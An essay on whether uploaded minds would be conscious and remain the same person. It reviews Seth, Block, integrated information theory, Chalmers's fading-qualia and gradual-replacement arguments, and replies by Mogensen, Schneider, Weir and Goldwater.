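Seth argues, in part, that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean division between hardware and software. Nitric oxide, for instance, carries signals by passing through cell membranes, so a replacement for the brain would have to track it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons may fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which would make their signalling part of how they maintain themselves.

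Even electronics can depend on their physical details in this way. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an imitation of natural selection to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures.

These examples show that a brain would be hard to copy, but not that a perfect copy would be unconscious. Seth replies that we learn little by imagining a perfect copy if the laws of nature rule it out. That would be a good answer if someone had shown that the laws of nature do rule it out, but no one has.

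The rest of Seth's case would apply even to a perfect emulation. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its prediction errors, and what we perceive is its best guess about what causes those signals. Many of these predictions concern the inside of the body and serve to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods arise from this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

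The regulation extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis, and computers do not do it. Seth links cells to perception through the free energy principle, a theory that living things persist by minimising a quantity that, under certain assumptions, amounts to error in predicting their own sensory signals. If he is right, perceiving and staying alive are fundamentally the same process, and a program that copied only the predictions would leave out their purpose, which is to keep the organism alive.

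He also mentions the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that electric fields from mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, help generate conscious states.

The difficult step is from "our feelings help keep us alive" to "only living things can feel". The woman's emulation could have a simulated heart and regulate its simulated blood pressure just as her brain did. Nothing would die if it failed to do so, but it is not clear why that should stop the emulation from feeling. Seth admits that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Another commentary on Seth, *Diverse Intelligence*, doubts that anyone can convincingly limit which materials could support consciousness.

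Block's version, in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), depends less on life. He distinguishes a role, a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. An abacus and a calculator can both fill the role of adding with different realizers. Computational functionalists think consciousness depends only on the role, but Block thinks it may also depend on the realizer.

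The realizer he has in mind is the brain's chemical signalling. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, one possible reason he considers for its importance is that chemical synapses let neurons inhibit one another, though he concedes that some electrical synapses do too. Another is that animals need chemical synapses to learn. Unlike Seth, he thinks the mechanism matters, not the material. He told Mindscape that neurons using different ions might do just as well if they worked in a similar way. He calls his view "equally plausible" and does not claim strong evidence for it.

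The blog post objects that every realizer, the physical mechanism that fills a functional role, has a role of its own at a lower level. If the chemistry matters, a computer could emulate the chemistry too. This would not satisfy Block, because transistors would still carry out the process, however many layers of chemistry the program described. He and the functionalists disagree about whether a described mechanism can ever replace a working one. Block accepts that explaining why biology matters would take a breakthrough.

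### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi founded, gives a different reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. On this theory, an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects in a physical system. Roughly, a system has integrated information to the extent that its parts together have causal powers they lack separately. The theory holds that consciousness occurs where integrated information reaches a maximum.

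In the woman's brain, billions of neurons act on one another directly and at the same time. An ordinary computer emulating her brain would store those neurons as numbers in memory, and a processor would fetch a few at a time, update them and write them back. The machine's wiring is the same whether it runs her emulation or a company's payroll. The theory ties consciousness to physical structure, so it implies that running her emulation would not give the machine her experiences. According to Kanai and Ma, Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that a conventional computer could do everything another system does and still not have the same experience by the theory's measure.

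On this view, a system doesn't have to be alive to be conscious. A silicon chip with a physical circuit for each of the woman's neurons, connected the way her neurons were, might be conscious. A network with no feedback loops would not be, however intelligently it behaved.

Critics attack this last claim with the unfolding argument. For any network with loops, one can build a larger one without loops that gives the same outputs over a fixed number of steps. According to integrated information theory, the first might be conscious and the second could not be, yet no test of their behaviour would tell them apart. Supporters can answer that the theory was never about behaviour. That answer is consistent, but it makes the theory's claims about machines very hard to check.

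### A functionalism that looks inside

Kanai and Ma want a form of functionalism that can also tell such networks apart. They illustrate it with a tiny system that has two internal values, x and y, and an input u, each of which is either 0 or 1:

x(t+1) = y(t), y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t), output(t) = x(t)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. If x and y both start at 0, and the input is a single 1 followed by 0s, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and keeps alternating.

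One can build this system in several ways. A looped machine has one physical component for x and another for y, and they keep updating each other. An unfolded machine has a separate component for each value at each step. A lookup table stores the right output for every series of inputs. Over a limited number of steps, all three give the same outputs.

The differences appear when an experimenter interferes with the internal parts. If the experimenter holds y at 0 in the looped machine, x becomes 0 at the next step and stays there. In the unfolded machine, no single component represents y over time, so the experimenter would have to fix each copy of y separately. The table has nothing that corresponds to y.

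Kanai and Ma hold that a machine has the same organisation as a brain only if its internal states would respond to interference as the brain's would. These states must also be real divisions in the machine's workings. Otherwise their account would face the philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection that even a rock carries out any computation if you label its states cleverly enough.

They then prove that if consciousness depends on this organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same consciousness, whether or not someone calls it a simulation. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. It doesn't show that consciousness does depend on this organisation. It is useful because critics must now name the structure that a simulation lacks. Seth and Tononi have already done so, so the challenge is harder for people who rely on the comparison with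 rain.

Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer could qualify as conscious. In its favour, an emulation can keep a lasting record of each neuron's state, and changing that record would change what happens next. But one processor may do the updating for millions of neurons, so supporters of integrated information theory conclude that the transistors have the wrong structure. Kanai and Ma reply that treating transistors as the units is an outside observer's choice, and that the system's real units may be combinations of transistors. They acknowledge that they have no rule for deciding which level of description counts.

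### The 2025 test

Experiments have not yet settled much of this. In the best-known attempt, an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agreed beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in Nature in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

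Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain makes information about it widely available, for example to memory, decision-making and speech. Its supporters think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Supporters of integrated information theory expected the important activity to be towards the back.

The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes inside the skulls of patients.

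The results matched some of each theory's predictions but not others. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features of what people saw.

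The two theories have opposite implications for uploading. A program could make information widely available in the way workspace theory describes, so if that is all consciousness requires, an emulation could be conscious. According to integrated information theory, an emulation running on ordinary hardware could not be conscious. Even a clear win for either theory would have left the question open, because the experiment compared activity in living brains, which are all made of the same material. AI researchers are also divided about machine consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years.

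### What the woman would need to keep

If Chalmers is right, the woman's upload must keep the causal organisation of her brain to be conscious, but not the material. Under workspace theory, it might not need much of that organisation either, as long as information still spread through the system in the right way. Kanai and Ma would require her internal mechanisms to be preserved, so a program that had only learned to answer as she would is not enough.

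If integrated information theory is right, the computer matters as much as the scan, because the same file could be conscious on one machine and not on another. Block thinks the machine may need something that works like chemical signalling to be conscious, and Seth thinks it may have to be alive.

A finer scan helps avoid leaving out details of the brain's organisation, but it would not give a computer physical feedback loops or a metabolism, because those belong to the machine and not to the program. The woman could try to meet every theory's requirements by asking for a living machine, wired like her brain and with a body to maintain. But such a machine could fall ill and die, which many people hope to escape by uploading.

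## If neurons were replaced one by one, could consciousness fade unnoticed?

Theories of consciousness disagree about what the woman's upload would need to be conscious, and nobody knows which is right. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to make progress without settling that question. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. He argues that the person's experience could not plausibly vanish suddenly or fade unnoticed, so it would probably remain. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't require any particular material, although he thinks it fails.

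### One neuron at a time

Chalmers argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience. That organisation must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

Chalmers begins by supposing his opponents are right. Dave (Chalmers himself, in the original) is at a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. Robot has the same functional organisation as Dave, but with silicon chips for neurons. It is in the same situation and says the same things, but feels nothing.

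Surgeons could turn Dave into a copy of Robot by gradual uploading, replacing his neurons with chips one at a time until no neurons remain. Tiny converters turn the brain's electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Neighbouring chips exchange digital signals directly, so the silicon region needs converters only at its edges. If glia turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those too. At every step, Dave behaves just as he would have without the surgery.

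If Robot feels nothing, Dave's experience must disappear at some point during the replacement. Suppose it disappears all at once, when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. They could then turn his experience on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this, and that the point where it happened would be arbitrary. If the surgeons replaced that neuron in smaller pieces, replacing just a few molecules would have to end Dave's experience.

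The flickering itself is not absurd. Mogensen points out that some researchers think ordinary experience comes in separate frames, with gaps we don't notice because we aren't conscious during them. But this would not explain why one neuron among billions should matter so much.

Now suppose that Dave's experience fades. Chalmers uses the name Joe for someone about halfway through the process. Joe sees pale pink where Dave would see bright red. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a twinge. But Joe has the same functional organisation as Dave, so he still admires the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. As far as anyone can tell from how his brain works, he believes what he says. Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

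Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. He says that in all the cases we know of, conscious beings can judge their own experience fairly well unless they are distracted or irrational. People's experience does fade as they fall asleep, but their behaviour and judgement change with it. He concludes that Joe's experience is probably as rich as Dave's, and that Robot is therefore conscious too.

The argument resembles the sorites paradox, which reasons that if taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain must be a heap. Chalmers replies that he never claims small changes can't add up. He allows that experience might fade step by step, and rejects the idea only because of what it implies about Joe.

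If the argument works for silicon, it also works for much stranger substitutes. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the neuron's job. These people could then take over one another's tasks until a single person did all the work, keeping written records of what every neuron would be doing. This resembles Searle's Chinese Room, and Chalmers accepts that the whole system would be conscious, though the person doing the work would not share its experiences. Some readers will take this as a reason to suspect a mistake in the argument.

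### Red, blue and a switch

Even if Robot is conscious, its experiences might differ from Dave's, perhaps with blue where he sees red. The argument about Joe doesn't rule this out, because someone whose colours had shifted halfway would still be right about how many shades they saw and how vivid those shades were.

Chalmers therefore offers a second argument. Suppose that replacing all of Dave's neurons would change his experience of red into one of blue. If surgeons replaced 10% of his brain at a time, at least two neighbouring stages would have to differ noticeably, because nobody could get from red to blue in ten steps that were each too small to notice. A person at the earlier of those stages could be given, as a backup, the silicon circuit he would have at the later one, with a switch that lets either that circuit or the neurons it would replace control the rest of his brain.

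He looks at an apple and flips the switch. The apple had looked red to him and now looks blue, and when he flips the switch again it looks red. But the two circuits do the same job, so he doesn't gasp, comment or even pause. Chalmers thinks it absurd that someone could watch this happen again and again, with full attention, and notice nothing.

He adds that if experience depended on details that don't affect how the brain functions, the colours we experience might be changing all the time, because the molecules in our brains are always changing. A defender of the biological view could answer that replacing some molecules in living tissue with others is a much smaller change than replacing the tissue with silicon.

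Chalmers limits each swap to about a tenth of the brain because, if half were swapped, one could say that this created a new person with no earlier experience to compare. He concedes that the argument doesn't rule out very slight differences, such as between two nearly identical reds, or changes at the edge of vision that nobody is attending to. In 1995 he thought this argument was stronger than the one about Joe, but according to Mogensen he has since changed his mind.

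### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers argues that his principle would hold even if no chip could, because it applies only to systems that share the brain's organisation. He is right, but this wouldn't help someone hoping to upload, because the principle would then not apply to any computer they could use.

The same goes for implants that surgeons might actually build. Suppose a chip fires exactly when the old neuron would have fired, but releases no neuropeptides and never changes its connections. It is not a perfect replacement, so the argument does not establish what the patient would experience. Searle suggested that replacing neurons might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers sets this aside as irrelevant to his principle, but it would be among the most important things for a patient to find out.

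Another gap is that the argument about the apple applies directly only to copies that run at the brain's own speed, because surgeons can't swap in a circuit that runs a thousand times faster than the rest of the brain. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed experience. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, is less sure. He notes that the brain's fastest work, such as keeping us upright or judging the flight of a tennis ball, is unconscious, and he wonders whether thoughts could pass too quickly for anyone to be conscious of them. This is speculation, but it matters because many people hope to think faster after uploading.

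Chalmers argues that, given how our world seems to work, there is almost certainly nobody like Joe. He accepts that the idea of Joe contains no contradiction, and he doesn't claim to have proved that Robot is conscious.

### Could Joe really be so wrong?

Searle tried to describe the fading without making Joe mistaken about his own experience. His patient goes blind as chips replace his neurons and wants to shout that he can't see, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could account for this horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game, and anyone who thinks silicon can't support a mind won't attribute the horror to the chips. If his thoughts could change this much without any change in how his brain worked, they would have almost nothing to do with his brain.

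So if Joe's experience fades, he is probably wrong about it. Brain damage shows that people can be very wrong about such things. People with Anton's syndrome are blind, usually because of damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but insist that they can see. They may describe the room they are in, and blame the light when they walk into the furniture. Some people paralysed on one side by a stroke likewise insist that they can move the affected arm. Doctors call this kind of unawareness anosognosia.

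Chalmers replies that these patients' ability to form beliefs is damaged. They confabulate, meaning they make up explanations and believe them, whereas Joe reasons as well as Dave does. The patients also fail when asked how many fingers someone is holding up, while Joe would answer correctly. Anton's syndrome is therefore not an example of experience disappearing while everything else stays normal. Some patients may have vivid mental images that they mistake for sight, in which case they are wrong about whether their eyes work more than about what they are experiencing.

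But the syndrome does show that people can remain confident that they are having an experience after they have lost it. Mogensen says that Chalmers needs to explain why Joe should be so much harder to accept than these real patients. If the only answer is that Joe's brain is working properly, Block has a good objection, which Mogensen reports. Joe's way of judging his own experience always gives the wrong answer, and it would be natural to call that a malfunction. Chalmers says that Joe functions as well as Dave because they have the same functional organisation. This assumes that organisation alone determines whether a mind is working well, which his opponents deny.

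Some theories also imply that healthy people have experiences they can't report. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has proposed that activity within small areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, even when the rest of the brain has no access to that activity. If he is right, even someone with no brain damage can have an experience without judging that they are having it.

The premise also rests on narrow evidence, because everyone whose judgements about their own experience have seemed reliable had a brain made entirely of living tissue. Someone who distrusts what Robot says about its feelings could reasonably distrust Joe too, since half of what produces Joe's words is the same silicon. Chalmers can reply that Joe is a conscious subject who could be mistaken, while Robot may not be a subject at all. But it isn't obvious why being partly conscious should make Joe's reports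 more reliable.

### A loss with no moment of error

Mogensen argues that a defender of the biological view can accept what Chalmers says about judging one's own experience and still reject his conclusion. Suppose someone replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time, keeping its shape. At some stage there would be no definite answer to whether it was still a bronze, but it would never become a bronze of someone else.

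Suppose Dave's vivid experience of the game is one large pattern of activity in a living brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity. On this account, there is no definite answer halfway through to whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience or none at all. Later the answer is definitely none. Joe never sees pale pink, and no one is ever definitely conscious and wrong about what he is experiencing.

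This requires two disputed assumptions. One is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find that hard to imagine, but Mogensen thinks it is also hard to believe that some animal in our evolutionary past was definitely conscious and its parent definitely was not. The other is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Without it, the surgeons could replace all the neurons that carry visual information first, and Joe would still hear the crowd but be blind without knowing it. According to holism, the neurons that carry the sound can't produce an experience of hearing by themselves. Chalmers accepts holism, with some reservations, so he can't easily object to it.

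Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, though we can't find them. On this view, replacing one particular neuron would end Dave's experience. Mogensen thinks this is less strange than it sounds. If he writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in fainter and fainter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left to read. Dave's experience might likewise represent bright uniforms until it ended.

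Mogensen shows that Chalmers hasn't proved consciousness would survive the replacement of neurons, not that the replacement would destroy it. Many people would want to stay awake during gradual uploading so that they could stop if anything seemed wrong. If Mogensen's account is right, staying awake wouldn't protect them, because they wouldn't notice if their consciousness faded.

### A reply from outside physicalism

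Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, accept that experience would fade. They reject physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical, and defend what they call biological idealism. On this view, experience is fundamental, and a living body is what an individual subject looks like from the outside. They compare a subject to a whirlpool in an ocean. It is made of the same water as everything around it but keeps itself going as a separate thing. Living bodies keep themselves going by constantly rebuilding themselves, which chips don't do.

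On their account, the brain marks off one subject's share of consciousness rather than generating it, and each neuron replacement removes part of that share. They suggest that the patient might feel this as depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves and their bodies. Thoughts would start to seem mechanical or foreign, until only a "speaking automaton" remained. The patient's behaviour would stay the same throughout.

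That is close to Searle's trapped patient, and it raises the same difficulty. If the patient finds his own thoughts foreign, nothing in how his brain functions reflects this. Idealists may accept that, because they don't think function determines what a mind is like. But anyone who doesn't already share their view has little reason to prefer their prediction to Chalmers's.

Bekkers and Ciaunica cite artificial limbs as evidence. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one person with a prosthesis described it as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But these people notice the strangeness and talk about it, and an artificial arm doesn't send the brain the signals that the old arm did. The examples suggest that imperfect replacements can feel wrong, but they give little reason to think that a perfect replacement would.

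Bekkers and Ciaunica also say that their view could be disproved. They say it would count against the view if someone's whole brain were replaced with silicon and the person's behaviour and self-reports stayed the same. But reporting is a kind of behaviour, and they have already predicted that behaviour would stay the same. If the reports did change, the chips would not have been perfect replacements.

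Chalmers has a similar problem. He says there would be no point in running the switch experiment, because he knows he would report seeing red throughout. He thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But his opponents expect the same report, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind.

### Multiplying with an implant

Agar asks whether a more modest experiment could help. Surgeons remove the parts of your brain that do arithmetic, store them safely so they can be put back, and give you an electronic implant that calculates in much the same way. You multiply 5 by 5, and the surgeons ask whether it feels any different.

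Agar thinks that if an implant took over your arithmetic, you might not notice any loss of thought, even if Searle is right that machines can't think. When the implant worked out five times five, you would be aware of the answer arriving and of getting ready to say "25", but that awareness could belong to the rest of your brain. Doing the sum slowly wouldn't help much. You might add up the fives and be aware of reaching 10, 15 and 20, but you couldn't tell whether the implant was thinking or just calculating without thought and sending each total to the part of you that is conscious.

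Arithmetic is an easy case for Agar, because multiplying may not feel like much. Replacing the brain's visual areas would risk far more experience. But a perfect visual implant would send the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient would say everything looked normal.

Agar compares gradual replacement with Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone whose implants worked perfectly would never fail in this way. Agar likens this person to a patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. The patient probably knows about her assistant, but the person with implants might not realize that the implants were doing their thinking. So if a mind did shrink as chips replaced its neurons, the usual warning would be missing, though the comparison gives no reason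 to expect a mind to shrink.

### Asking the upload

The simplest test would be to ask people who had already uploaded. Kurzweil expects them to be so convincing, and so annoyed with anyone who doubts them, that the rest of us will accept they are conscious. Chalmers similarly thinks that once our friends and relatives have partially uploaded and behave normally, calling them zombies will seem like calling people of another ethnicity zombies.

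Both may be right about what people will come to believe, but Agar points out that Searle would predict the same behaviour. If someone doubted that an unconscious upload was conscious, it would go through the machine equivalent of examining its own mind and then insist that it was. It wouldn't be lying, because it wouldn't know that it was deceiving anyone, but its sincerity wouldn't show that it was conscious. The upload of the grieving woman would say that it missed its brother whether or not it felt anything.

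A complaint would be more informative than the lack of one, which doesn't prove that all is well. If the woman had loved music and the upload said that music no longer moved it, something in the copy would probably have changed.

### Schneider's tests

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a version of the implant experiment called the Chip Test. A chip temporarily takes over from one region of your brain while you examine your own experience. If the kind of experience that region supports is still there, you conclude that the chip can support consciousness. If that experience is missing, you can't rule the chip out, because it may just be badly connected.

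Udell and Schwitzgebel object that Schneider's chip test has an "audience problem" (*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, 2020). People who want such a test worry that a system could seem conscious without having the right processes inside. They should have the same worry about a person with a chip, whose report that everything still looks vivid depends partly on what the chip does. People without this worry don't need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel still consider the test progress, because it might satisfy some theorists whose views fall in between.

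Schneider and Edwin Turner designed another test, the AI Consciousness Test. It is meant for an AI that has had no internet access and has learned little about minds. Testers ask the AI about ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving the permanent deletion of its program. If the AI grasps these ideas easily, the best explanation is supposed to be that it knows consciousness from its own experience.

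It would be hard to give the machine enough knowledge to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers. Udell and Schwitzgebel mainly object that a mechanism unconnected with consciousness might explain the answers equally well. The test would not work on an upload, which would remember a lifetime of human talk about feelings, souls and death, or on a language model trained on ordinary human writing.

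### What behaviour can reveal

Behavioural tests can detect any loss that changes what a person can do or is inclined to say, if they cover the right behaviour and run for long enough. An upload that confuses shades the original could tell apart will fail a colour test. One that can't form new memories will fail a test of what it remembers from the day before.

Testers should measure these abilities directly rather than rely on what the upload says. An imperfect copy might have lost both an ability and the means of noticing the loss, like a patient with Anton's syndrome. It might say that it could see perfectly well, yet bump into furniture. Anosognosia may therefore be more useful as a warning about real implants than as an argument about Joe.

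Changes in feeling are harder to measure but often detectable. If an upload grieved less than the woman did because its makers had left out some hormone, it would probably cry less, sleep better and talk about her brother less often. People who knew her well might notice the difference before the upload did.

If feeling could disappear while the brain's organisation stayed the same, neither behavioural tests nor the upload's own introspection would reveal the loss. Better scanning and modelling would correct the upload's colour vision, memory and grief until it passed every test the woman could have passed, but they would not provide a test for whether it felt anything.

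## Would the upload be the same person, and does that matter?

Suppose the functionalists are right and the woman's upload would feel everything she would have felt. It would miss her brother and plan to visit his grave. Before agreeing to destructive uploading, she could still ask whether she would be the one standing at the grave, or whether she would be dead and someone else would stand there with her memories. Philosophers disagree about the answer, and some think the question matters much less than it seems to.

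### What it takes to survive

Theories of personal identity are accounts of what makes someone at one time one and the same person as someone at another. On the biological view, you survive only as long as your living brain or body does. On the psychological view, you survive through psychological continuity, an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character in which each stage causes the next. The causes matter because a stranger who had all your memories by chance would not be you.

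Both views are reductive, meaning they take identity to consist in ordinary facts about bodies or minds. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, illustrates this by asking whether England was still the same nation after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Once we know what happened to its people, territory, culture and government, there is nothing left to discover. We can only decide how much change to allow before we call it a different nation.

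According to the further-fact view, being you is a fact over and above all the physical and psychological ones. If surgeons replaced half your brain with silicon, someone would wake up with the other half and many of your traits. It is natural to think that this person must either be you or not be you. Defenders of the further-fact view think there is a further fact about whether the person is you, so they agree. Some of them explain this fact by an indivisible soul.

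If the upload is conscious, the three views have roughly these implications:

| View | Destructive uploading | Gradual uploading | Nondestructive uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | You die. | You die once too little living brain is left. | You stay in your body, and the upload is someone else. |
| Psychological | You survive. | You survive. | Two people continue your mental life, and philosophers disagree about which of them, if either, is you. |
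| Further-fact | Nobody can tell. | Nobody can tell. | At most one of the two is you, presumably the original. |

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers has no settled view of his own, and he gives an argument for each side. The pessimistic argument starts with nondestructive uploading. Yesterday a machine copied Dave's brain into a computer without harming him. There are now two conscious beings who remember being Dave. BioDave has the old brain and body, and DigiDave runs on the computer. BioDave will naturally regard himself as Dave and DigiDave as a copy, and most people would let BioDave keep the house. The argument continues:

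1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If he is not Dave then, he is not Dave when the procedure destroys the original brain either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave as DigiDave has, and they can't both be Dave. If they were, they would be the same person as each other, but BioDave may be asleep while DigiDave is reading. This supports the first premise without relying on BioDave's belief that he is Dave. DigiDave is equally convinced that he is Dave, since he remembers walking into the clinic and believes the procedure worked, and neither's conviction proves anything. Carboncopies fairly complains that people call the upload wrong because the person in the original body says so.

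Some philosophers reject the first premise. Michael Cerullo defends a theory of branching identity, on which one person can continue as two. Weir objects that if two things are the same thing, they must have all the same properties, so Dave would be both asleep and awake. A defender could reply that Dave is asleep in one place and awake in another. But then he would seem less like a particular man than like a novel, which can exist in many copies at once.

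Others reject the second premise. According to closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. When BioDave exists, he is the closest and DigiDave is a copy. When the procedure destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest, so he is Dave. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether a body in another room is still alive, even if nothing about DigiDave himself is different.

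In Parfit's version of the psychological view, identity is psychological continuity that does not branch, so it also depends on whether anyone else continues the same psychology. Taken literally, this means that Dave stops existing when a machine makes a perfect copy of him, even if his original body gets up from the scanner and drives home. A closest-continuer theory avoids that result by favouring the original body, but it gives no basis for choosing between two equally good uploads.

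### One per cent a month

For the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. After 100 months, none of the living brain is left. Chalmers assumes that Dave stays conscious, as he argued in the case of Joe, and reasons:

1. At the end of each month, Dave is the same person as he was at the start of it.
2. If so, the person at the end of the hundredth month is the same person who began the treatment.
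3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that some small replacement kills Dave. As in his argument about consciousness, Chalmers can make the replacements smaller, until they would have to say that losing a single neuron kills Dave. In that case, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us without our knowing it.

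Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but not having all of it replaced. So surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the last. Weir is right about that, but the later bricks kill him because his brain stops working at some point, whereas Dave's never does. Weir answers that this difference matters only if keeping a brain's functions going keeps the person going, which is what Chalmers wants to prove. Even so, a pessimist has to explain what kills Dave if his brain keeps working.

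One could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly. Chalmers sees no reason to believe this, and he worries it would imply that the normal replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us too. A defender of the biological view can reply that a brain is still living tissue after its molecules are replaced.

Chalmers has another argument for the same conclusion. If Dave stays awake while his neurons are replaced a few at a time, his stream of consciousness is continuous. There is therefore a single stream from beginning to end, and so a single person. Schneider and another philosopher, Joseph Corabi, object that "continuous" is ambiguous. If it means only that someone is conscious at every moment, that could be Dave at first and someone new later. If it means that the same person is conscious at every moment, the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

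That is a good objection to the argument as a proof. But it does not show that gradual uploading is any riskier than an ordinary activity like eating lunch, because nobody can check that the person who finishes lunch is the person who started it either.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives when the surgeons take years, he presumably survives when they take hours, minutes or seconds. It is hard to see why he should die if they replace everything at once. Instant destructive uploading would then be a form of survival, which contradicts the conclusion of the BioDave argument.

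Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages carry Dave's identity from the brain to the computer. Most people would say that a ship survives if its owner replaces the planks one by one, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers doubts that ships tell us much about people, because whether a ship is still the same one seems partly a matter of how we choose to use words. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident about gradual uploading and says he would happily choose it over an ever slower biological life.

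### Replacing a brain or copying it

He may not be able to choose gradual uploading, because it needs a living brain and he may die before the technology exists. Chalmers suggests that doctors might one day reactivate a preserved brain, like waking someone from a long coma, and then upload it gradually. If they can only scan the brain, the patient has to hope that a copy is good enough.

Corabi and Schneider think that instant uploading probably creates someone new, and that gradual uploading has the same problems. However long it takes, they argue, there will be a dramatic moment when the computer puts the data together and a new mind begins. Chalmers replied that they had misunderstood gradual uploading. He said that the brain goes from 100% biological to 99% and so on, and that no new mind begins at any point.

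Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, finds the misunderstanding natural, because he thinks what Chalmers calls gradual uploading isn't uploading. As a child, Goldwater wondered how his father's fax machine could send a piece of paper down a telephone line when the paper was still there afterwards. The machine was sending instructions for printing another piece of paper. Uploading a file works the same way, so he argues that a person could be uploaded only if the person *is* the information in the brain, not the brain or anything else that stores it.

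That would make a person an abstract object, like a novel. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if other copies exist, but a painting doesn't survive the burning of its canvas, however good the photographs are. Goldwater argues that the standard theories of identity all treat people like paintings, including the psychological view, although talk of "transferring" memories makes that view sound compatible with surviving an upload. A brain transplant moves memories together with the thing that holds them, while uploading reproduces only their contents.

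A psychological theorist could accept all of this about paper and still deny that it applies to people. If being the same person is only a matter of having the right chain of mental causes, one person might exist first in a brain and later in a computer. Goldwater thinks no material object could change so radically, but part of the dispute is whether a person is bound to one kind of material.

Goldwater answers some quick objections to the idea that people are abstract objects, though he does not claim that they are. Parfit thought it would be inappropriate to love something abstract as we love a person, but Goldwater points out that people love symphonies. Others object that abstract objects don't do anything. He replies that their physical copies do, just as someone who believes he is a soul can say "I run fast" when his body runs. This reply works less well for suffering. If Dave has a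 toothache, it hurts at a particular time and in a particular copy, and when he worries about pain, he is worried about that copy.

Goldwater's main objection to Chalmers is that replacing parts inside a skull, at any speed, never amounts to sending information somewhere else. It produces a cyborg who still depends on one body, so surviving it would be no evidence that anyone could survive a scan. But if the replacement devices send the neurons' work by radio to a computer outside the skull, it is hard to say whether the surgeons are replacing parts of Dave or sending him elsewhere.

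Wiley and Koene argue that gradually replacing a brain's neurons is equivalent to scanning the brain and building a copy elsewhere. They start with slow replacement, speed it up until every neuron is replaced at once, and then argue that this is no different from scanning and copying. If no step changes who survives, either both methods preserve the person or neither does.

*Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual replacement but not scanning and copying, because the two methods differ in immanent causation. This is, roughly, how a thing's earlier states cause its own later states, rather than changes in something else. During gradual replacement, Dave's brain keeps working and each new chip joins a system that is already running. In scanning and copying, his brain produces a file, which then produces another system.

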